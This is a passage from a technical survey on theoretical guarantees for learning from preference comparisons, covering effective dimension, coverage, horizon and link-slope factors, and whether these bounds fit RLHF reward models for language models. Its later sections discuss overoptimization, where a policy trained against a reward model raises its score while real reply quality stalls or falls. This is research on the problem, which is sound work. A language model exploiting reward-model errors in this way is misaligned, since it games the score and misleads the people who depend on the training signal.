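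For trajectories, the horizon's effect on the effective dimension depends on whether all steps share one reward function. Pavlovic and colleagues assume they do, so PROSTO sums the features of the H steps. The sum stays in the one-step feature space, so the rank does not grow, but its norm can be H times that of one step's features. If the j-th eigenvalue decays like j^(−p), the gain is at most of order (nH²/λ)^(1/p). The horizon contributes a factor of H^(2/p), which is 7.4 for H = 20 and p = 3. PROSTO cancels this factor by making λ proportional to H², but the confidence width includes √λ, which reintroduces a factor of H.

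PARTED allows a different reward function at each step, so the rank of its sum kernel can be H times the one-step rank. The log-determinant is at most the sum of the H one-step log-determinants, because the determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks.

The rank can be below this limit when some reward shifts are undetectable. On the chain with two actions per step, the one-step rank is 2 and the stacked features have 2H coordinates. Because every trajectory takes exactly one action at each step, the trajectories span only H + 1 dimensions and their differences span only H. For H = 20, there are 40 coordinates, but only 21 directions can be measured from total rewards and 20 from comparisons.

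### How fast the gain grows

If the eigenvalues decay like j^(−p), the one-step gain is of order n^(1/p), up to logarithms. For the Matérn family on d-dimensional inputs, p = 2ν/d + 1, where ν measures smoothness. *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Vakili and Olkhovskaya, 2024) also classes neural tangent kernels as having polynomially decaying eigenvalues.

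Lin Chen and Sheng Xu proved in 2021 that, on inputs of length 1, the ReLU tangent kernel and the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 have the same function space. As two inputs move apart from the same point, both kernels initially fall in proportion to the distance between them, not its square. Inputs of length 1 in d-dimensional space form a sphere of dimension d − 1. Putting ν = 1/2 and dimension d − 1 into the Matérn formula therefore gives p = d/(d − 1) for a ReLU network, so the gain is of order n^((d−1)/d).

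The table below ignores constant factors and, in the last three rows, logarithms.

| Eigenvalues | Order of the gain | Gain at n = 10⁶ | √(gain/n) | gain/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nonzero | 50 log n | 691 | 0.026 | 0.69 |
| e^(−j) | (log n)²/2 | 95 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| j^(−3) | n^(1/3) | 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| j^(−3/2) | n^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.10 | 10 |
| ReLU tangent kernel, d = 10 | n^0.9 | 251,000 | 0.50 | 251 |

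For the ReLU kernel with d = 10, a bound of √(gain/n) is still about 0.5 after a million samples, and halving it takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many samples. A bound of gain/√n increases as samples are added whenever d is above 2, because the gain then grows faster than √n.

These rates describe inputs spread over the whole sphere. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension s, the same reasoning suggests a gain of order n^(s/(s+1)), which still outgrows √n when s is 2 or more. Nguyen-Tang and Arora quoted a worst case of n^((d+1)/(2d)) for VIPeR, which is n^0.55 at d = 10. For evenly spread inputs, the eigenvalues imply an exponent of 0.9, so VIPeR's bound would grow much faster than their formula suggests.

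### Where the second factor of √gain comes from

One factor of √gain comes from summing the penalties, and a second often comes from the confidence width. *Open Problem* (Vakili, 2024) describes when the second factor appears in ridge regression. If the inputs do not depend on the label noise, the width at a fixed input depends on the confidence level but not on the gain. If a learner picks each input after seeing earlier labels, the standard width also contains √gain.

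The difference is large when the eigenvalues decay slowly. At a gain of 251,000, the extra factor is about 500. If the inputs are independent, one can instead apply the interval separately to each of a million candidate inputs, which for δ = 0.05 needs a factor of √(2 log(10⁶/0.05)), or about 5.8. Data logged by a fixed behaviour policy meets the independence condition, but data logged by a learning algorithm may not.

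Kayal and colleagues obtain the smaller width for comparisons even though their learner chooses the pairs. In each round, the learner repeatedly compares the two remaining actions whose reward difference is most uncertain, and this uncertainty does not depend on that round's labels. At the end of the round, it fits the preference model and discards actions that are unlikely to be the best. The bound on total loss over T comparisons is of order √(gain(T)·T), compared with gain(T)·√T for an earlier algorithm.

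The covering numbers in value iteration widen the intervals further. In the bound that Pavlovic and colleagues use, the logarithm of the covering number can grow like ε^(−4/(p−1)) as the tolerance ε shrinks. The ReLU kernel with d = 10 has rate p = 10/9, so the logarithm can grow like ε^(−36), and halving ε can multiply it by about 7 × 10¹⁰.

At this rate of decay, some theorems still guarantee that the average loss goes to zero, but extremely slowly. Vakili and Olkhovskaya prove regret of order T^((3p+5)/(4p+4)) after T steps of a continuing task without episodes. At p = 10/9, halving the bound on average loss takes 2⁷⁶ times as many steps. For PROSTO, with a kernel that decays at the same rate, it takes 2³⁸⁰ times as many rounds.

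### The bounds side by side

The table lists the factors in each bound. Each offline entry multiplies 1/√n, and a dash means the factor does not apply. The two tangent-feature rows give the bounds derived earlier for a linearized network.

| Result | Labels | Data | Objective | Coverage | Power of H | Complexity | Link slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (NeuraLCB) | Action rewards | Offline | Suboptimality | C_emp | – | √d̃ | – |
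| Zhu and colleagues | Action pairs | Offline | Suboptimality | Feature norm | – | √d | 1/γ |
| Tangent features, one decision | Action pairs | Offline | Suboptimality | Feature norm | – | √D | 1/γ |
| Verma and colleagues | Action pairs | Online | Error in reward differences | Feature norm | – | √d̃ | 1/γ |
| Mehta and colleagues | Pairs with a random opponent | Online | Loss in the worst context | None | – | Gain | Up to 1/γ |
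| Kayal and colleagues | Action pairs | Online | Regret | None | – | √gain | Early comparisons only |
| Nguyen-Tang and Arora (VIPeR) | Step rewards | Offline | Suboptimality | C_sa | 5/2 | d̃ | – |
| Xu and colleagues (PARTED) | Total rewards | Offline | Suboptimality | Smallest eigenvalues, as constants | 2 | D_eff | – |
| Ren and Xie (OPAC) | Total rewards | Offline | Suboptimality | √C_sa | 2 | Hidden in logarithms | – |
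| Ren and Xie (OPAC) | Trajectory pairs | Offline | Suboptimality | √C_sa | 2 | Hidden in logarithms | √(1 + 1/α_C) |
| Zhan and colleagues (FREEHAND) | Trajectory pairs | Offline | Suboptimality | C_r | Through C_r and γ | √log(bracketing number) | 1/γ |
| Tangent features, H decisions | Trajectory pairs | Offline | Suboptimality | √(C_sa − 1) | 1/2 | √D | 1/γ |
| Pavlovic and colleagues (PROSTO) | Trajectory pairs | Online | Regret | None | 5/2 or 3 | Power of the number of rounds | 1/γ |

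The objectives differ, so regret must be divided by the number of rounds before it is compared with suboptimality. Kayal and colleagues also measure loss by how far the best action's chance of winning exceeds one half, and converting this into reward adds further constants from the link function. The FREEHAND row and the last tangent-feature row assume known transition probabilities.

Horizon powers are hard to compare too, because D_eff, D and 1/γ can all grow with H.

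### Putting numbers into the bounds

For NeuraLCB, take C = 10, d̃ = 100, two actions, λ = 1 and n = 100,000. There are N = 200,000 inputs, so the leading term is

10 × √(100 log(200,001) + 2) / √100,000 ≈ 1.1.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this guarantees nothing. Without the logarithm, the term would be 0.32. With the logarithm, reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 17 million records if d̃ stays at 100. If a repaired proof replaces √d̃ with d̃, the term becomes C·d̃/√n, which is about 3.2 before logarithms.

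With D_eff = 100 and H = 20, PARTED's bound of D_eff·H²/√n equals 40,000/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. No policy can lose more than 20, so the bound is uninformative unless the log has more than 4 million trajectories. A bound of 2, or 10% of the possible reward, requires 400 million trajectories. If 100 is instead the one-step rank and the sum kernel has rank 2,000, the bound falls below 20 only with more than 1.6 billion trajectories.

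OPAC's printed order, H²√(C_sa/n), omits the logarithm of the size of each function class. For a class with D parameters, this logarithm is about D log n, so the full bound also depends on the dimension that appears explicitly in PARTED's bound. With C_sa = 2, the printed order falls below 20 after 800 trajectories, which looks far better than PARTED's bound on the same labels but leaves out this dependence.

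If the critic and policy classes contribute a factor of 100 log n under OPAC's square root, the bound falls below 20 only after about 1.1 million trajectories. Most of OPAC's apparent advantage over PARTED comes from the notation. The remaining difference is partly real, because PARTED's covering argument contributes an extra √D_eff, and partly due to the logarithms still missing from PARTED's figure of 4 million.

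For p = 3, Pavlovic and colleagues bound PROSTO's regret after K rounds by the larger of H^(5/2)K^(5/6) and H³K^(3/4), divided by the link slope and multiplied by logarithmic factors. At H = 20, the H³ term is larger for the first 64 million rounds. Even without the link-slope factor, the bound on average regret per round falls below 20 only after about 5 × 10¹¹ rounds.

The bound for tangent features over H decisions shows most clearly how the factors multiply. When label noise dominates, a guaranteed error of ε requires about

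n = 2·D·H·(C_sa − 1) / (γ²ε²)

comparisons. Take D = 100, H = 20, C_sa = 2 and ε = 0.1, with total rewards scaled so that predicted differences are at most 1 and γ = 0.197. The formula gives about 10 million. Doubling D, H or C_sa − 1 doubles this number, as long as the other factors stay fixed.

If D grows with n, each remaining factor has a much larger effect on the required n. When D = n^0.9, the product of the remaining factors must equal n^0.1, so n is that product raised to the tenth power. The required n rises from 10 million to about 10⁵⁰, and doubling C_sa − 1 multiplies it by 1,024 instead of 2.

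### Which factors are necessary

The coverage factor C in NeuraLCB's bound can probably be reduced to √C. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues list an earlier pessimistic bound, for finite tables of contexts and actions, that contains only √C. Their own proof switches from the best policy to the behaviour policy and then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Reversing these steps would give √C, because the average norm is at most the square root of the average squared norm, and changing policies multiplies the average squared norm by at most C. This would reduce the leading term in the example from 1.1 to about 0.35. The same change should work for VIPeR.

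A factor of √C is harder to avoid. Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √((C − 1)/n) for general trajectory rewards, so the number of trajectories must grow in proportion to C − 1.

**Effective dimension.** For the Matérn family, the slow rate of √(gain/n) does occur in the worst case. Kayal and colleagues cite a lower bound of order ε^(−(2+d/ν)) on the number of numerical measurements needed to find an action within ε of the best, even if the learner chooses where to measure. With ν = 1/2 on a sphere of dimension 9, the bound is of order ε^(−20), or about a million measurements at ε = 0.5. This agrees with the last row of the growth table.

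Their upper bound for comparisons has the same order, though they call the match informal. The lower bound assumes Gaussian noise, while the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise. Because the orders match, the second factor of √gain in a bandit appears to be an artifact of the proof.

The answer is less clear over many steps. In 2024, Vakili posed two open problems about kernel-based decision processes: whether any algorithm can drive the average loss to zero, and what the best rate is. His earlier paper with Olkhovskaya had claimed a near-optimal rate, but Pavlovic and colleagues describe an apparent flaw in its covering argument. They credit a later paper by Maran and colleagues with the first sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels when the learner observes the reward at each step. The best rate for trajectory comparisons remains unknown.

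**Horizon.** OPAC's H² factor matches a lower bound for total-reward labels with enough noise, except for terms that depend on the size of the function classes. For step rewards, the lower bound that Ren and Xie cite corresponds to a loss of H^(3/2)/√n, while VIPeR's bound has a factor of H^(5/2). At H = 20, VIPeR's extra factor of H means its bound needs 400 times as many trajectories as the lower bound for the same loss.

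One factor of √H in this gap comes from splitting the logged data into H groups. The other arises because the proof allows for noise of size H in every target. The variances of the next-state values along a trajectory add up to at most H², so the noise cannot be that large at every step. Proofs that use this fact usually save a factor of √H.

**Link slope.** Kayal and colleagues' learner avoids most of the factor 1/γ by discarding poor actions, so later comparisons are between actions of similar quality. The constant in the confidence width is 6 from the second round onward. The first round still uses the full value, and the guarantee holds only once T passes a threshold.

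An offline learner cannot arrange for closer comparisons. If the log contains many, the exponential factor may come mostly from the proof, but in the earlier gambling example it is real.

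## Do the bounds fit reward models trained on logged human preferences?

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline for tuning a language model. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate example replies, and this reference model writes the pairs of replies that people compare. The reward model is usually another pretrained language model with a new output layer, called a head, that returns a single number. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to maximize

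E[score] − KL(trained model ‖ reference model)/η.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a reply to the reference model's, averaged over the trained model's replies. A large η means a weak penalty. Companies' production recipes may differ from this published one.

As this training continues, the score keeps rising, but the quality people see in the replies levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. Pessimism should prevent it, but the tangent-kernel guarantees depend on assumptions that the pipeline only partly meets.

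| Assumption | Status in reward-model training |
|---|---|
| Random initial weights and an extremely wide network | Fails |
| Training stays close to the linearized network | Fails in part on similar tasks, unmeasured for reward models |
| Nonsingular kernel matrix | Doubtful |
| Penalty based on the network's gradients | Absent, with a KL penalty in its place |
| Bradley–Terry labels | An approximation of unknown quality |
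| Independent pairs | Unmeasured |
| Log covers the target policy | Holds near the reference model and weakens as the policy moves |

### Is a fine-tuned model close to its tangent?

A reward model starts from pretrained weights, and at most its head is randomly initialized. Its layers are a few thousand units wide, but the proofs for neural bandits need widths like 10⁴⁰. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) extends the tangent-kernel argument to pretrained transformers, including a pretrained network with a new random head. It proves that, under squared loss, the kernel changes by at most order 1/√m during fine-tuning, where m is the width.

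The proof assumes that the pretrained weights lie within a distance of order 1/√m of a random starting point, so pretraining must leave the tangent features almost unchanged. If this were true of real models, pretrained features would be hardly better than random ones, and there would be little reason to start from them. The proof also scales attention scores by 1/m instead of the 1/√m used in ordinary transformers.

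Measurements are more informative here. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model, with its linearized version. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small low-rank correction to selected weight matrices, and a penalty of strength λ that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values. The two tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a review is positive (SST-2). The gap in the table is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions.

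| λ | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 79.7% | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 80.2% | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.179 | 80.2% | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.138 | 79.6% | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.106 | 74.6% | 0.320 | 89.3% |

If these are per-example averages, the gaps are large. Replacing a 95% prediction with a 50% one gives a KL divergence of 0.49, which is less than the SST-2 gap without a penalty. A penalty of λ = 10 reduces the gap by about a third on CoLA and a fifth on SST-2, with almost no loss of accuracy. A penalty of λ = 50 reduces it further but lowers accuracy on CoLA by five points.

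Rahimi Afzal and colleagues read the results more favourably, as evidence that regularization makes linearization a good model of fine-tuning. They also prove an upper bound on the gap, but this bound grows with training time and stays positive even for a network that is exactly linear. They note that Malladi and colleagues assumed linearization in an earlier kernel theory of fine-tuning, and that it failed in some of those researchers' own experiments.

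These tests used cross-entropy loss, as reward models do, but their inputs came from the training task. A reward model also has to score replies from a policy that has moved away from the logged data. The linearization could be less accurate on those replies, and none of these papers measures its error there.

The neural bandit proofs also assume that the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue is above zero, but Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found it almost always close to zero with only 32 examples. Ridge regularization stabilizes the computation but does not make the assumption true.

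### How fast the eigenvalues of a real model fall

Sun and Raskutti also measured the tangent kernel of GPT-Neo-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100 random examples from each of six tasks. They fitted a power law in which the j-th eigenvalue falls like j^(−p), and found p between 1.02 and 1.24. The ReLU kernel with ten-dimensional inputs, whose bounds barely improve with more data, has p = 1.11.

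For a task that scores how related two sentences are, p = 1.2 and the information gain grows like n^0.83. A bound of order √(gain/n) then falls like n^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data. This extrapolation is rough because it relies on a matrix with 100 rows, which gives no information about how the eigenvalues behave beyond the hundredth. But it doesn't support the hope that pretraining leaves the kernel with only a few important directions.

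Sun and Raskutti reach a more hopeful conclusion from the same numbers. At p = 1.2, their theory predicts a mean squared error of order n^(−0.55), so halving the typical error takes only about 13 times as much data. Within each group of three tasks, the model also learned fastest on the task whose eigenvalues fell fastest, but with so few tasks, differences in difficulty could explain the order.

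The two rates differ because mean squared error averages over inputs like those in the training data, so it can be small even if the error on a few inputs is large. A confidence bound has to hold for every input, including the replies a policy produces when it is trained to score highly. Good test accuracy on logged pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will stay accurate when a policy is optimized against it.

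### The labels and the people who give them

The Bradley–Terry model requires log-odds to add up. If the log-odds of preferring A to B and of preferring B to C are both 1, the log-odds of preferring A to C must be 2. Pooled preferences from labellers with different tastes can violate this even when each labeller follows the model exactly.

Suppose half the labellers give A a reward 4 higher than B and rate B and C equally, while the other half rate A and B equally and give B a reward 4 higher than C. As a group, they prefer A to B 74% of the time and B to C 74% of the time. A reward model fitted to these two rates predicts that they prefer A to C 89% of the time, but the true rate is 98%. No set of three rewards fits all three rates, so collecting more labels does not remove the error.

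Careless answers reduce the effective number of labels by more than the number of careless answers. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study labels that a privacy mechanism flips at random with a known probability q. They find that flipping reduces the effective number of labels from n to (1 − 2q)²n, which is 64% of n when q = 10%.

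The loss is much worse for large reward gaps. Without flips, labels for a pair with a gap of 6 almost always agree, so the rare exceptions carry information about the size of the gap. When 10% of labels are flipped, most exceptions come from flips. Based on the variance of the labels, measuring the gap to the same accuracy then takes 58 times as many labels as it would without flips, while the formula implies 1.6 times as many. For rewards between 0 and B, the error bound in the same paper contains the factor e^B/(1 − 2q)², which seems too small when B is large and flips occur.

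Zhou and colleagues show that an adversary does more harm by changing labels after the random flipping than before it. To undo the flipping, the learner has to magnify the labels, which also magnifies any changes the adversary made afterward.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the labels are independent. The proofs assume each label is an independent draw, but a few dozen people may produce the whole log, each applying the same tastes to every pair. Suppose 40 labellers make 2,500 comparisons each, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of only 0.01 for some trait, such as a liking for long replies. The 100,000 comparisons then give about as much information about the wider population's view of that trait as 3,800 independent ones.

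### One action, or two hundred

A written reply can be treated as a single action, so that H = 1, or as a series of steps, one for each token (a word or part of a word). When the reply is a single action, coverage compares the probabilities of whole replies. If the trained model makes every token of a 200-token reply 5% more likely than the reference model does, it makes the whole reply 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times as likely.

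When each token is treated as a step, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The transitions are known and deterministic because each new token is added to the text. Every language model is a Markov policy because the state contains the whole history. But this also makes the state–action ratio C_sa equal to the whole-reply ratio, again about 17,000.

Treating each token as a step also makes the bounds worsen with the horizon again. For rewards that are sums over steps, the earlier bound C_r² ≤ H(C_sa − 1)/2 gives 1.7 million, while using the whole-reply ratio directly gives 17,000. If each token could earn between 0 and 1, the rewards of two replies could differ by 200, and one over the link slope would be about 10⁸⁷. Treating tokens as steps can help with policy optimization, where an algorithm can estimate the value of a partial reply, but it does not make the reward easier to learn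 from comparisons of finished replies.

How much a ratio of 17,000 matters depends on which replies have it. Suppose every token is either polite or rude, and the reference model generates polite tokens 50% of the time and the trained model 52.5%. A reply of 200 polite tokens is then 17,000 times likelier under the trained model, but either model has almost no chance of generating it. The KL divergence over 200-token replies is only 0.25. If reward depends only on the number of polite tokens, the squared coverage norm is also 0.25, because the average number rises by 5 and the difference in that number between two logged replies has variance 100.

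For a *typical* reply to become 17,000 times likelier, the trained model would have to pick polite tokens about 65.5% of the time. The KL divergence is then 9.8, and the squared coverage norm is about 9.6. A norm of this size is still manageable, but only because one known feature determines the reward. Density ratios matter again if the reward model can represent functions that differ only on a few replies, because its errors may then lie on exactly the replies that training made likelier.

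### What a KL penalty adds

The usual pipeline doesn't penalize uncertainty about the reward. Its KL penalty partly compensates by keeping the policy near replies like those in the log, but that penalty depends only on how often the reference model generates a reply, not on which replies people compared. In the earlier log, whose comparisons never link reply 1 to reply 3, shifting the policy from reply 1 to reply 3 adds as much KL divergence as shifting it from reply 1 to reply 2.

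Theorists have recently proved that the penalty also makes learning faster, if one measures success by the penalized objective itself. The best policy for this objective is

π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(η r(s, a)).

If the learner uses an estimated reward in place of r, it loses about η/2 times the variance of the estimation error across replies. For example, if two equally likely replies have equal rewards, the estimated gap between them is 0.1, and η = 1, the loss is about 0.001. Without the KL penalty, the same error can cause a loss of up to 0.1. Since the squared error in the reward falls like 1/n, the loss can also fall like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

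Earlier proofs of this faster rate needed a log that covers all policies. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) needs coverage only of the best policy, π*. Its method subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward and then applies the formula above. The proof follows a path of policies from π* to the learned one. Because the penalized estimate never exceeds the true reward, the mean squared error along this path is largest at π*, so only coverage of π* matters. The paper reports the same rate for comparisons.

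The coverage coefficient in this theorem can be large. For a reward that is linear in d features φ, it is the average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ under π*, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log. Even if π* equals the reference model, this average is d. The size of the function class contributes roughly another factor of d, so the error is of order ηd²/n. If the networks in the class can change the score of one reply without affecting others, the coefficient again depends on the density ratio.

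The faster rate also applies only when the target loss, ε, is below 1/η. Zhao and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of records needed for a loss of at most ε, and it is proportional to the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε². Ackermann and colleagues use a penalty weight of 0.05, so η = 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty saves data only when the target loss is below 0.05.

### Is greedy choice enough?

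Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the uncertainty penalty in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* and still obtain a 1/n rate. Their argument uses the formula for π*, which implies that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, no candidate for the best policy can make a reply more than e^η times as likely as the reference model does. A log that covers the reference model therefore covers every candidate to some extent, including the one the learner picks by mistake.

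For Bradley–Terry labels, they prove that a loss of at most ε takes

n ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) C log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient C is 1 if the reference model wrote both replies independently. The following table shows how the other factors depend on η. It also shows how much the best penalized policy improves if 0.1% of the reference model's replies earn 1 and the rest earn nothing.

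| η | Largest probability ratio e^η | Share of good replies after training | 6η e^(2η+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 120 |
| 5 | 148 | 13% | 1.8 million |
| 9.8 | about 17,000 | 95% | about 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | almost 100% | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

The guarantee needs little data only when the penalty is so strong that the policy can hardly improve. With η = 9.8, which allows the ratio of 17,000 from the 200-token example, it requires far more logged data than anyone could collect. The proof replaces the coverage term for the best policy with a term exponential in η. If the reward model's scores have a range wider than 1, one must multiply η by that range, which makes the exponential even larger.

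The experiments of Wu and colleagues are a weak test of the offline claim because the learner collected its own comparisons. They also used η = 1, six actions and rewards linear in a few features. Greedy choice had only slightly higher total loss than optimistic exploration, but the results could be very different with a real preference log and a weak KL penalty.

The same paper has a version without the Bradley–Terry assumption. It directly models the probability that one reply beats another, so it allows cyclic preferences, and the policy competes against the best opposing policy. At η = 1, the constant rises from 120 to about 95,000.

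### Deep networks without linearization

Another way to avoid the tangent kernel is to treat the network as a flexible class of functions and ask how well it can approximate a smooth reward. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with ReLU networks trained on comparisons. The network can learn features freely, and the reward does not have to lie in the tangent kernel's function space.

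The bounds also assume that people usually have a clear favourite, meaning that in most contexts the best action beats every other action with a probability well above one half. This margin condition has a parameter α between 0 and 1 that measures how often this holds, and a larger α means clearer preferences. If the mean squared error of the reward model is M, the greedy policy's loss is at most of order M^(1/(3−2α)). The exponent is 1/3 without the margin condition (α = 0) and approaches 1 as α approaches 1.

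The exponent of 1/3 seems too pessimistic. In any context, the greedy policy loses at most the error on the best action plus the error on the chosen one. If M is the sum of the squared errors over all actions, the average loss is therefore at most √(2M). This bound has exponent 1/2 and holds without a margin assumption.

Clear preferences help because a small error cannot reverse a large gap. This large-gap condition is hard to meet for written replies. Almost any excellent reply has a near-copy that differs by a comma, and people will prefer each about half the time, so the gap between the best reply and the next best is close to zero for nearly every prompt. The condition could be more realistic for choices among a few distinct products or images.

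The number of comparisons needed grows quickly with the input dimension. For a reward with smoothness s and inputs of dimension d, the error M falls like n^(−s/(d+2s)), where n is the number of comparisons. With s = 2, d = 10 and the clearest possible preferences, halving the loss takes 128 times as many comparisons. Without the margin condition, it takes about two million times as many under the theorem as printed and 16,000 times under the direct argument.

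If the input is instead a 768-dimensional vector from a model such as RoBERTa-base, halving the loss takes 2³⁸⁶ times as many comparisons, even with clear preferences. Real replies may occupy a much smaller region of that space, but the theorem does not use this. The theorem also requires a network whose depth grows like √n and parameters that exactly maximize the likelihood. Its error sums over all actions, so estimates must be accurate even for replies that no sensible policy would write.

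### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

The bounds discussed so far mostly assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues instead assume that human preferences are too complex for the reward model to represent, so the best fit depends on which replies one averages over.

Suppose people like longer replies up to 100 words and dislike them beyond that. If a reward model is linear in length and the log contains replies of 40 to 100 words, it scores longer replies higher. An unlimited log from the same source would produce the same line, and the policy would keep writing longer replies. Tangent-kernel bounds exclude this failure by assumption. A pessimistic penalty may not prevent it, because the penalty measures how little data there is in a direction, and a long log makes it small even if the straight line is wrong.

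Their remedy is to refit the reward model on the same labels with importance weights. The weight of a logged pair is the probability that the current policy would write both replies, divided by the probability that the reference model would. Pairs that resemble the current policy's output then count for more. If no weight exceeds W, Ackermann and colleagues prove that the refitted model's excess loss on the current policy's replies is at most

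4W·R_n + W·L √(2 log(2/δ)/n),

where R_n measures the richness of the model class and L is the largest loss on a single pair.

The usual coverage problem is worse for this bound because the weight multiplies the probability ratios of both replies. If each reply is 17,000 times likelier under the current policy, the weight is about 300 million. The second term is then below L only when n exceeds W², or about 10¹⁷. The bound also covers only the reward model's loss, not the quality of the resulting policy.

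In practice, the researchers used much milder weights. They compared the current policy with a mixture of the two distributions, which limits every weight to 10. They then raised the weights to the power 0.001, which lowers the limit to about 1.002. A weight falls to one half only if the pair is about 10³⁰¹ times less likely under the current policy. The weights therefore barely change the data the refitted model trains on.

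The full method nevertheless worked well. It alternates between refitting the reward model and training the policy, and at each stage the KL penalty is measured against the policy from the previous stage. A large published reward model took the place of human labellers. Averaged over three runs on a summarization task with Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the final summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training. On a chatbot task, the method gained three or four points.

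An ablation shows that much of the gain came from the moving KL penalty.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with the moving KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Each row is a single run, and win rates in the main experiment varied by two or three points between runs, so the one-point gain from refitting in the two-stage version could be chance. The three-stage result is better evidence that refitting helps, though it doesn't show that importance weighting is the reason.

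When GPT 4.1 Nano, a small commercial language model, labelled the data and judged the results, the full method reached a win rate of 70.4% and standard training reached 57.0%. The reported win rates come from models, not people.

### Where the tangent kernel still helps

The rival theorems assume that the best-fitting reward function has already been found, whereas tangent-kernel theory also addresses how gradient descent finds it. Stopping early has roughly the same effect as a ridge penalty, which helps explain why brief training can suffice. Sun and Raskutti use this to explain why two to five passes over the data are typically enough for fine-tuning. If the pretrained model is already close to the target function, the best stopping time comes early, and further training mainly adds noise and lets the kernel drift.

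The tangent features also produce a separate uncertainty estimate for each comparison between two replies, which neither a KL penalty nor a bound on average error can do. For a full language model, this estimate requires a lot of storage. With 1.3 billion parameters and four bytes per number, the gradients of 100,000 logged comparisons would take up about 500 terabytes.

With LoRA, the memory and compute requirements are more reasonable. One setup of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues had about 37,000 trained weights in the kernel, so the covariance matrix Λ would take up about 5.5 gigabytes. Computing kernels for 32 examples took them between half a minute and four minutes, while the corresponding fine-tuning runs took between three minutes and 13 hours. They used the kernel to predict which tasks and layers would train well, but did not test it as a measure of uncertainty about individual replies.

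The theory fits best when developers freeze the pretrained network and train only the head. The tangent features are then the activations of the last hidden layer. The score is exactly linear in the trained weights, so there is no linearization error, and the network need not be wide. With ridge regularization, the logistic loss has a single minimum that gradient descent can reach. GPT-Neo-1.3B's head has about 2,000 weights, and computing the penalty for a new reply takes a few million multiplications. Sun and Raskutti note that, under squared loss, this case reduces to standard linear regression.

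The pessimistic bound for a single decision then applies directly, provided the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward is linear in the frozen features. In NeuraLCB's experiments, frozen features performed badly, but those features came from a random network. Pretrained features should be much better, though a linear model on them could still fail in the way Ackermann and colleagues describe.

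Their experimental setup could test the penalty. Because another model provides the "true" reward, researchers can compute the reward model's error on every reply the trained policy generates. They could then check whether the errors are largest where the frozen-feature penalty is largest, and whether subtracting the penalty delays overoptimization more than a KL penalty of the same average size does.
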